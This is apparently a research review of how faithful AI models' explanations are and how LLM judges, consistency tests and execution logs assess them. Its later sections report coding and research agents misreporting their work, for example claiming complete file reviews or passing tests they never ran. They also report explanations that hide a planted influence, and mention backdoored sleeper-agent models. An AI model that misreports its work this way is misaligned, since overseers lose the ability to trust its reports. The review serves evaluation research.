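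The effect was largest for the open-source judges, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. It fell by 4 to 13 points for the four proprietary judges that showed the same pattern. The researchers ran the proprietary models with reasoning at its lowest setting, which might have made them easier to mislead. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict. The effect grew when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into one response, as a chatbot normally would. On the second set of images, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those shown with a plain justification. Adding a red box around the object named in the wrong answer lowered this to 50.3%.

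Judges are harder to mislead when they know the answer, but they can still be misled. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. The researchers did not test plain justifications on these questions. Beyond questions about images, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds that verdicts on web agents can change when only the reasoning text differs.

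### Known errors in mathematical reasoning

JUPE judges rate the answer, but in *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) had judges rate the reasoning itself, using errors placed at known steps. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judges saw either one step with the steps leading up to it, or the whole solution.

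| Test | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: original steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: original solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: exact altered step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

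The detection rates are high, but so are some of the false alarm rates. On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 12 points more errors than GPT-4.1. Yet d′ is 2.15 for both models, so DeepSeek caught more errors only because it flagged more steps of both kinds, faulty and correct. On whole solutions, every judge flagged at least 40% of those with no inserted error. The direction of a judge's bias evidently depends on the task, since the JUPE judges were too willing to accept, whereas these judges, when asked to find a faulty step, often reported one that wasn't there.

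Judges were better at detecting altered steps that involved calculation. The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed, and it most often missed moderate rewrites that still read naturally. When it wrongly accepted a step, its reasoning tended to contain an assertion that the step "directly follows" instead of a check.

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked for a coverage score from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps deleted, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. With 10% deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 95% of the solutions the top mark, so its scores can't be used to rank them. The size of the overestimate is uncertain because the reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, rather than from people.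 The three judges date from 2025 and each task used a single prompt, so newer models or better prompts might do better.

### Clinical reasoning

In medicine, a judge usually can't check a reasoning step by calculation. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UroReason, a benchmark built from 40 real cases in children's urology. A small language model recommended the next step for each patient and gave its reasoning. Two physicians then labelled the 305 segments of that reasoning as correct, incorrect, hedged or partly true. Any segment not labelled "correct" counts as problematic.

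One patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urethral opening. The model cited both facts, then leaned towards reassurance without further imaging. The physician thought this was misdirected and would have considered the urine stream, possible surgery on the opening, and follow-up imaging. Each sentence sounds like something a doctor might write, so a judge needs clinical knowledge to see what is wrong with the recommendation.

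The eight judges accepted between 82% and 99% of the correct segments, but they also accepted most of the problematic ones. Specificity, the share of problematic segments that a judge flags, ranged from 0.04 to 0.41 according to Kohli and colleagues, although GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.43 in their own results. The published rates imply that 145 segments were problematic and that the worst judge, Qwen3-30B, flagged 6 of them. On a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, the same judges had specificities between 0.22 and 0.86.

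The miss rates of up to 96% are for "problematic" segments, not only false ones. That category is deliberately broad and includes hedged sentences, which a judge can accept without accepting a false claim. The benchmark also covers only one specialty and the reasoning of one small model. Even so, a developer who used these judges to decide which segments a doctor could skip would let most of the questionable ones through.

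Kohli and colleagues propose using the language model only to decide whether earlier segments support a later one. An algorithm then accepts a segment if it can trace the support back to the description of the case. For four open models, this raised specificity from 0.04–0.23 to 0.51–0.64 but lowered the share of correct segments accepted from 0.95–0.99 to 0.52–0.59.

The method looks much better on Kohli and colleagues' summary measure, the harmonic mean of the two rates, because this measure heavily penalises a judge with one very low rate. The ordinary average changes much less, from 50–61% for direct judging to 55–58% for the new method (guessing would give 50%). So the main effect is that the method misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. It also tests only whether the text supports itself, so conclusions drawn coherently from a false premise can pass, as Kohli and colleagues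 acknowledge.

### The reasons judges give for their own verdicts

Judges often explain their verdicts, and a developer might read these explanations to decide whether to trust the judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether the explanations can be trusted. They showed five small open models a document and two summaries of it, and asked which summary was better and why. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The researchers changed only the labels between runs, swapping them, leaving them out or replacing them with uninformative badges.

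Without labels, judges that gave a direct verdict almost never declared a tie between the paraphrases, but preferred one and gave a reason. When the researchers first showed swapped labels and then revealed the original ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, although neither summary had changed. This suggests that the labels strongly influenced the judges, but some of the reversals may have occurred because the judges tend to change their verdicts after any correction. In a separate comparison, swapped labels alone barely moved direct verdicts towards the summary that the labels favoured.

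The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes adopted language that matched the labels, while the other three models rarely did. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change in the explanations of 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. By their formula, a score of 0.5 already means that two explanations have nothing in common, which is implausible for explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The finding that explanations change is therefore more credible than the reported size of the change. The study covers only summaries and small models and reports no confidence intervals.

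Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge first write notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, with quotations. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards and has to derive its scores and verdict from them. With this procedure, judges changed their verdict after the labels were corrected in only 5–22% of cases.

They also declared a tie on 82–94% of the paraphrase pairs. A tie is reasonable for two paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always declares one will look stable regardless of the labels. Pairs with one clearly better summary would be a stronger test. Naming the four criteria without fixing the notes in advance did little to prevent reversals. It also made judges more susceptible to padding. Adding redundant text to a summary shifted their verdicts towards it by 9–14 points, compared with 4–11 points for judges without criteria.

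### Correcting for the judge's bias

A simpler remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested five such additions on ten judges that were shown persuasive explanations. The most effective addition told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, and it increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms (for example, from 30% to 37.5%). The next best told the judge to work out its own answer first, and it increased rejection by 13%. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive helped less.

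The effect of the conservative instruction varied widely between judges. It raised the rate at which Gemma 3-12B rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points, to above its rate without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rate by 1.0 point. Telling judges to be stricter is a sensible correction because explanations mostly make them more lenient, but a developer would need answers already known to be right or wrong to find out how strict a particular judge should be.

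Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to cancel the bias by turning the evaluation of a single chain of thought into a series of pairwise comparisons. They cut the chain at some point and have the model write a second continuation with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. The model then judges which continuation follows better from the shared beginning. They repeat this at several points and with several kinds of flaw. The final score is

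score = (share of comparisons that the original wins) × (the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer)

In one example, a right triangle has a side of length 7 opposite an angle whose sine is 0.7. In the original reasoning, the hypotenuse is 10 and the remaining side is √51. The flawed version gives the remaining side as 10 because it treats that side as the hypotenuse. The model judging the two versions wrote both, so any bias towards its own fluent writing should favour neither, and a preference for the original should reflect the reasoning.

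This method controls well for style. But a win shows only that the original is better than a version with an added flaw, so a chain that already contains one error could beat a version that contains two. The method also requires many more model calls than a single rating, although one variant reduces the number by sampling only a few cutting points.

Sun and colleagues mostly test the method by using it to choose among several chains of thought and measuring how often the chosen chain has the right answer. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of competition mathematics problems, the method's accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 82.8% for self-consistency decoding and 78.7% for a single chain. On grade-school problems, the same version of the method reached 91.8%, slightly below both alternatives. The method ranked first or second in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

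These results provide little evidence about whether FACT-E detects false explanations. Half of the score is the model's confidence in the answer, which could account for some of the gains in accuracy. A test with faulty worked examples in the prompt also measures the accuracy of the final answers. In one case that does concern the explanation alone, the model correctly answers that 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but adds the irrelevant remark that any number raised to the power 0 is 1. The chain scored 0.596, a penalty for an unnecessary statement rather than a false one.

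## The case that agreement between outputs does not establish faithfulness

Consistency checks don't reward fluent prose, so they avoid the main weakness of plausibility judges. But Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these checks measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful, because the checks never examine the process that produced the answer.

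A model's answers and explanations can agree without the explanations accurately describing how it reached the answers. The model has learned to imitate both, and the computations that produce them may not share parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank mention sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Such a model's outputs could agree in every test that lacks the trigger.

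Researchers who make this case treat every passed test as provisional, because the next edit may reveal an inconsistency. They compare the existing tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector, which measures signals that the suspect can't easily suppress. Problems can take a long time to surface. For example, researchers took some time to discover that systems trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first could answer correctly without seeing the first, because of a bias in the data.

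Parcalabescu and Frank concede that looking inside the model would not by itself show whether an explanation is faithful. Nobody has established how far the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful, and shared parameters can also produce contradictory outputs. They conclude that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

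### Why a consistent trace may not have produced the action

Foutter and colleagues prove a version of this claim for driving models. The explanation e has three parts: a description of the scene (e₁), a justification (e₂) and a label for the manoeuvre (e₃), such as "turn right". In a mechanistically faithful model, each part depends only on the one before it:

p(e, a | x) = p(e₁ | x) · p(e₂ | e₁) · p(e₃ | e₂) · p(a | e₃)

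The consistency checks cover five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and label, label and trajectory, and justification and trajectory. The product of the five results, F, is 1 if every pair passes and 0 otherwise. Proposition 1 states that if the checks never err, F = 1 for every trace that a mechanistically faithful model produces.

Four of the pairs are neighbours in the chain. In each, the model generates the later part from the earlier one, and the proof assumes that this step respects the earlier part's meaning, so a check that never errs returns 1. The remaining pair, justification and trajectory, skips the label. In a faithful model, the justification can affect the trajectory only through the label, so the content of the trajectory must trace back to the justification, and this check also returns 1. The product of the checks is therefore 1.

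Real checks make errors, and the errors accumulate. If each of the five checks were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a perfectly faithful trace would pass all of them only 59% of the time. Consistency is also necessary for faithfulness only if the model uses words the way its readers do. A model that steers left whenever its label is "turn right" satisfies the formula, because its trajectory depends on the label, but it fails the check.

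The converse of the proposition is false, because two cars that meet the fallen tree can produce the same outputs in different ways. Car A generates a description of the scene, a justification for changing lanes and the label "change lanes", then computes its trajectory from that label. Car B computes its trajectory directly from the camera image, while another part of its network generates a matching description, justification and label. Both cars output the same text and trajectory, so F = 1 for both. Editing the tree out of the image doesn't distinguish them either, provided that car B's trajectory also depends on the tree. Their behavior differs only if someone overwrites the label with "keep lane", in which case car A stays in its lane and car B still changes lanes.

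Overwriting the label doesn't require access to the model's internals. Lanham and colleagues did something similar when they inserted mistakes into a chain of thought and compared the answers. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is therefore too broad if it means that comparing outputs can never reveal such a bypass. The objection is strongest for post-hoc explanations, because overwriting them can't change the action.

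### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Whether car B's explanation is faithful depends on the definition. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which requires that an explanation reflect how the model made its decision, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the decision depend on the written reasoning. Car B's explanation can be faithful in the explanatory sense because the tree did determine the trajectory, but like any post-hoc explanation, it can't be causally faithful.

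They give two reasons for measuring these properties separately. First, more capable models may solve a growing number of tasks without writing out any reasoning, so it may be hard to make their answers depend on written reasoning. Second, an answer can depend on text in which the model uses words in its own way, as with the car that steers left at the words "turn right".

Siegel and colleagues also reply to Parcalabescu and Frank, arguing that if inserting a word shifts the model's answer probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. The explanation either reports that dependence or omits it, so they think it is reasonable to call the comparison a test of faithfulness. They add that tests of a model's internals can go wrong too. Contrast Consistent Search, for example, was designed to detect from a model's activations when it gives an answer that it internally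 represents as untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

This reply is more convincing for failed tests than for passed ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a failed test in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The model answered each version only once, so the switch may be due to chance, but a model that followed its stated principle would not swerve at all.

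Across the 18 models in that paper, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. The explanations still helped on average, removing between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. A user can judge from these results how far to rely on the explanations when predicting behaviour, whichever computation produced them.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, partly because some tests are easy to game. In the word-insertion test by Atanasova and colleagues, a model that repeats its entire input as the explanation always mentions the inserted word and so never fails. Over many insertions, Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between how much a word shifts the answer probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. In one example, Llama 2 (70B) judges whether a text about four horses contradicts the statement "The horses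 are scrawny." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" raised the model's probability for "contradiction" from 24% to 94%, and its explanation mentioned the word.

On sentence pairs like this one, the model failed the original test 29% of the time, and the correlation was 0.41. On a set of common-sense questions, it failed less often, 24% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.08. Its explanations there tended to mention inserted words whether or not those words mattered, possibly because the explanations repeated much of the question.

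Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, prove that a model can get a perfect score on the original test with explanations that carry no information about which words mattered. Such explanations score at most zero on the correlation measure. The paper also repeats Atanasova and colleagues' caution that passing the test doesn't imply that an explanation is faithful, even though failing it indicates that the explanation is unfaithful.

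### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses a four-step calculation based on how much each input token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It doesn't need specially written inputs or a reader to interpret the explanation.

1. Take one output token, hide different subsets of the input, and record the probability that the model gives to that output each time. The Shapley value φⱼ is the average amount by which revealing input token j raises this probability. An exact calculation for p tokens would need 2ᵖ subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 of them.
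2. Divide by the total size of all contributions, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|, so that the values for the answer and the explanation are on the same scale.
3. Repeat this for every token of the explanation and average the ratios. This gives one number per input token for the explanation, cⱼ, to set against the corresponding number for the answer, pⱼ.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ / (√Σⱼpⱼ² · √Σⱼcⱼ²)

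A score of 1 means the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to the answer and to the explanation. A score of 0 means the two patterns of contribution are unrelated, and a score of −1 means they are opposites, so every token that makes the answer more likely makes the explanation less likely.

In one test item, the model has to say which statement is against common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. Suppose only "lobsters", "ocean" and "mountains" matter, and they contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to the answer. If they contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.28/0.44, or 0.64. If they contribute 0.2, 0.2 and −0.6, because "mountains" makes the explanation less likely, CC-SHAP is −0.64.

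### The comparison of eleven models on five tasks

Earlier papers had tried their tests on different models and data, so nobody could tell whether the tests agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven of these tests, along with CC-SHAP, on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the results for chains of thought on the sentence-pair task. Each percentage is the share of explanations that a test counted as faithful.

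| Test | Llama 2 (7B), base | Llama 2 (7B), chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a wrong answer | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Cut the reasoning off early | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| CC-SHAP (average) | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

For the base version of Llama 2 (7B), the results range from 1% to 58%, and a test of its post-hoc explanations on the same task gave 65%. The choice of test also determines whether the base or the chat version looks more faithful. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, rarely changes its answer after the edits, so it passes the tests where the answer should stay the same and fails those where it should change.

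These disagreements show that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but some of them may still measure faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues designed their tests to expose different faults, so the pass rates should differ. However, if passing every test were necessary for faithfulness, at most 1% of the base model's chains of thought could be faithful, and none of GPT-2's. It is more likely that some failures have causes other than unfaithfulness, such as a clumsy edit or a model that doesn't understand the edit.

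CC-SHAP agreed most often with Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test, though only weakly. With 100 examples, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, and the correlation between the two tests did so in only 9 of the 55 combinations of model and task. The average CC-SHAP scores lay between −0.37 and 0.35. The highest was GPT-2's, on a task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%, so a model can score high without understanding the question.

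Parcalabescu and Frank found that chat models were mostly more consistent than base models, except in the Falcon family, and that consistency showed no trend with model size. Siegel, Heess and colleagues later tested 75 models by inserting words into the input and found that larger models were consistently more faithful. Their tests cover many more models, but they measure only whether explanations mention the words that mattered.

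### Whether CC-SHAP escapes the objection

Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. They claim only that it comes closer to the model's internals, because it tracks how each part of the input affects the output probabilities. Self-consistency is easily confused with faithfulness. For example, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) describes CC-SHAP as an assessment of self-consistency but lists it under "Faithfulness Metrics".

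CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation states. Suppose the phrase "women's chess club" leads a model to reject a candidate and also leads it to write that it rejected her because of her degree. The phrase then contributes heavily to both outputs, so CC-SHAP can be high even though the explanation is false. A true explanation could also score low, because writing a grammatical sentence draws on different input words than choosing "yes" or "no" does.

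Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object to the Shapley values themselves, because hiding arbitrary combinations of words produces fragments unlike the model's usual input. They replaced nonsensical statements with sensible ones, using cases where a small model judged both correctly. After the replacement, Shapley values gave the changed words more weight than the rest in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for a technique called activation patching.

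In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an original and an altered input, then copies one internal state from the original run into the altered one. The more this restores the original output, the more that state matters. Yeo and colleagues repeat this for each token position and layer, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compare the two maps by cosine similarity. On one set of common-sense questions, CC-SHAP fell from 89 to 15 out of 100 between the 9B and 27B chat versions of Google's Gemma 2, while the new measure fell only from 39 to 37. The new measure uses the model's internals, but it also ignores what the explanation states, so the cover story about the degree could still score well.

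*NeuroFaith* (2025) does use the explanation's content. It extracts the concepts mentioned and calculates what share of them matter in the model's internal processing. This penalises false reasons but not omissions, so an explanation that names one real influence and leaves out the chess club can still get the maximum score.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The explanations omit a major influence on the answer, but the omission doesn't show whether the model used the expert's opinion internally while writing the explanations.

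To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the models' activations that encodes which option the expert chose. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the choice almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and editing the activations along it affected the output at the explanation stage more than editing along a random direction did. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which contain no information about the expert's choice, produced 61–76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on what the expert had said. A fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that internal use of the sentence is "not established", though the models may still use it by some other route.

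### The proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. The tests assume that a model behaves the same way each time, that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, and that removing part of an input shows how much that part mattered. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its prediction. It may still classify the sentiment of a review after someone removes every word that expresses sentiment, because it relies on what it learned in training.

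Better experiments can address some of these problems. Researchers can run a model several times, as Rastogi did, and compare a meaningful edit with an irrelevant one. Herrewijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation, as in Madsen and colleagues' redaction check.

The paper proposes that researchers also evaluate actionability, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. An experiment could measure whether people with access to explanations decide more accurately, faster or with better-calibrated confidence than people without them. The paper is an opinion piece and reports no such experiment.

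A doctor can use the patient's record to check a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis, whether or not those arguments produced the model's own view. But a useful explanation can't replace a faithful one when someone needs the actual reason for a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a complement to faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

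## The case for scoring against an external reference

Consistency checks and reference-free scoring take most of their evidence about the model from the model itself. An external reference comes from outside the model, so it can contradict an explanation that is fluent and agrees with the model's other outputs.

In an example from *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), an AI agent with access to a simulated company's records had to find out whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee named Jamie on 2 March 2026. The agent answered that Jamie had created no page that day and that a colleague had created the relevant one, citing a meeting and another wiki page. Flynt showed the question and the response to two language models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence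 is the wiki software). But the page existed, and the agent's tool-call record shows that it never opened the page. GroundEval, a program that scores agents from such records without a judge, scored the response 0.000.

The judges saw neither the record nor the correct answer, and they might have done much better with either. As it was, they had no way to tell whether the model had searched thoroughly or only said it had.

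### What each kind of reference can certify

| Reference | What it can certify | In the wiki example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | What the agent did | The agent never opened the page | Whether its conclusion was true |
| State of the environment | What was true | The page existed | Whether the agent had looked for it |
| Correct action | What the agent should have done | Open the page and answer yes | What led the agent to do something else |
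| Measured causal effect | What changes the agent's action | Whether the answer changes if someone puts the page in the prompt | Influences that the experiment didn't vary |

Even with a log, a record of the environment and the correct answer, an evaluator could not tell why the agent answered no. It might have decided before searching, or the other wiki page might have misled it.

Explanations often include claims about what the model did, and logs are a good way to test them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and worked out from their tool calls which files each had read. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete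 runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

A language model classified the reports, but it had the list of unread files, so it only needed to work out what each report claimed. This is much easier than deciding from the text whether the claim was true.

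Sometimes a log contains no action that could have produced the claimed result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only read files and searched the text of the tests. In other sessions, the log may show the action but not whether the claim is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program for finding errors in code and filtered its output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line shows that the check ran, but not that it found no errors. Someone would have to read the full output or run the check again to find out.

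It also matters who writes the log. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window. The mail server's log shows that the email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. An auditor with only the agent's log could easily have counted the email as approved.

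Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that every action has an entry. Zhao therefore asks auditors to compare the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, and to return the verdict "undecidable" when a necessary record is missing. Even a complete set of records can't show what the person who confirmed the email understood or intended. Similarly, an agent's logs can't show its reasons.

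### Scoring from the record of tool calls

GroundEval compares each run with a "contract", a machine-readable list of what the agent has to check, which records it may use and up to what date. It covers three kinds of question: whether something is absent from the records, what a given employee could have known at a given time, and whether one event caused another. The program scores the answer and the agent's search separately, then combines them:

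score = (wₐ · answer score + wₜ · search score) · (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the kind of question, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the rules on access and dates. For questions about absence, the search gets 0.7 of the weight, because an agent can guess "no" without looking. In the wiki example, the search score was 0.273 and v was 0, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

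The 0.000 therefore reflects only the answer, and any scorer with the correct answer would have given the same score. The log shows the agent's mistake, which was to claim that the page was absent without opening it. It would also show if an agent had reached the right answer by guessing.

Deterministic scoring always gives the same log and contract the same score, but that score can still be wrong. In another example, the agent had to decide whether Patty, from human resources, could have known about a design discussion. It answered yes because she had attended a meeting with the people involved, although her role had no access to the transcript. The agent also made seven tool calls that her role did not permit. Flynt reports a combined score of 0.230, which is exactly the weighted search score (0.6 × 0.384), so the penalty for violations seems to be missing.

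The evaluation covers 96 questions and one agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On questions about absence, the agent's average answer score was 0.359 with access to the company's records and 0.487 without. On causal questions, it was 0.063 with the records and 0.220 without. Incomplete searches may have misled the agent, as in the wiki example, but guessing may also score well on these questions. The results are better evidence that GroundEval can diagnose individual failures than that its averages measure an agent's ability.

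### Ground-Truth Alignment

Knowing the correct action, r, lets an evaluator score the reasoning and the action separately, as Dong and colleagues do for phone agents. Their Ground-Truth Alignment metric is the share of steps on which the reasoning implies the correct action. Comparing both the implied action f(e) and the executed action a with r gives four possible outcomes. The percentages below are for the agents GUI-Owl-7B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, in that order, on CAGUI, a set of tasks in Chinese apps.

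| | Executed action correct (a = r) | Executed action wrong (a ≠ r) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning implies the correct action (f(e) = r) | Both correct: 58%, 83% | Execution gap: 22%, 2% |
| Reasoning implies another action (f(e) ≠ r) | Reasoning gap: 3%, 8% | Both wrong: 17%, 7% |

These two agents need different fixes. GUI-Owl-7B often wrote down the right step and then failed to carry it out. AgentCPM-GUI-8B rarely did this, but more often took the right action after reasoning that implied a different one. Dong and colleagues suggest that it learned shortcuts from the screen to the action from its training on Chinese apps, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

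Across six models and three datasets, the execution gap ranged from 2.28% to 21.75% of steps and the reasoning gap from 2.06% to 10.57%. The reasoning was correct more often than the action in 14 of the 18 model-dataset combinations. Both gaps were smaller in larger models, but the size of the reduction is unclear. The paper reports an execution gap above 10% for its 72B models, but lists gaps of about 9% for the 7B versions on the same dataset.

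The largest source of uncertainty is the evaluator that infers f(e). It agreed with human annotators on 77% to 94% of steps, depending on the model and dataset, so its error rate is often larger than the gaps it is used to measure. For GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI, the evaluator was wrong on 21% of the checked steps, and the execution gap was 22%. The accuracy figures don't separate errors that widen the gap from errors that narrow it, so it is unclear how much of the gap is real.

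Even these figures may be optimistic. Dong and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the 1,800 sampled steps because the annotators disagreed or at least one found the step undecidable. The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, is also one of the models under test. Given its own reasoning and the same screenshot, it may repeat its earlier action, which would hide some of the mismatches.

Repeating a judgment can reduce random errors. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), the researchers have a judge model infer the action from the same reasoning several times, then take the most frequent answer. They tested this on 324 steps where the reasoning matched the action and 324 where it didn't. With GUI-Owl-32B, the procedure classified 88% correctly. Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as misreading an icon.

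### Using the comparison to choose training cases

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to decide what to correct in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole response. If an agent writes that it will tap the + button but then launches an app, the low score makes both the correct plan and the wrong action less likely. Rewarding agreement between plan and action wouldn't fix this, because the agent could also earn that reward by changing its plan to justify the wrong action. Comparing both with the correct action shows which one needs to change.

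PACT selects responses in which the plan matches the correct action but the executed action is wrong and doesn't match the plan. It then changes the training in two ways:

- Protecting the plan: training no longer makes the words of the plan less likely. If A is the training signal for the response, the words of the plan receive max(A, 0) instead.
- Repairing the action: training compares the agent's reasoning followed by the correct action with the same reasoning followed by the wrong one, and makes the correct continuation more likely.

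All other responses go through ordinary training, and the reward itself doesn't change.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the model trained with PACT completed 80 tasks (68.97%), compared with 70 (60.34%) after ordinary training. This difference is modest and could partly be due to chance. On 369 desktop tasks, the number completed rose from 151 to 163.

Simpler versions of the method help show what the reference contributes. One version corrected wrong actions regardless of the plan. It completed 71 phone tasks, and its actions matched its plans on 80.0% of the steps the researchers could judge, compared with 83.7% after ordinary training and 89.7% with PACT. We would expect this lower match rate if a model learns to take the right action after a wrong plan. Another version selected the same cases as PACT but didn't protect the plan, and completed 73 tasks.

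Cai and colleagues also compared PACT with the unprotected version on 30 steps where ordinary training had produced a valid plan but a wrong action. On 24 of these steps, both models followed their stated plans. A consistency check would have passed both models on all 24, but PACT's plan was correct on only 18 and the other version's on 13.

### Writing the explanation from the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, don't rely on the agent to explain itself. A separate system writes the explanation from the agent's log:

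1. The system converts the log into a sequence of actions and observations, and a language model splits the user's goal into small requirements.
2. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the agent's own notes or the output of its tools support it. Each proposal has to point to an entry in the log, and a program discards those that don't.
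3. The program combines these three yes-or-no values into one of eight labels. For example, "ungrounded" means that the agent treated a requirement as settled although the log contains no evidence for it.
4. A language model turns the resulting report into prose, using only what the report contains.

Human annotators built reference reports for 32 logs from 12 questions. The system's reports recovered 81.6% of the requirements in the reference reports, while reports that the same language model wrote in a single attempt recovered 6.1%. The difference is this large partly because the scoring was strict and counted a requirement as missed if any detail was wrong. The system did worst on the study's third agent, where it recovered 64.4%.

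The system's reports also helped a judge detect unfaithful explanations. When the judge compared explanations with the reports, it rejected 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the log. It also raised many false alarms, rejecting about 20 of the 70 explanations that people had accepted, as inferred from the published rates. When it rated completeness, the judge caught only 9 of the 25 explanations that people had marked down.

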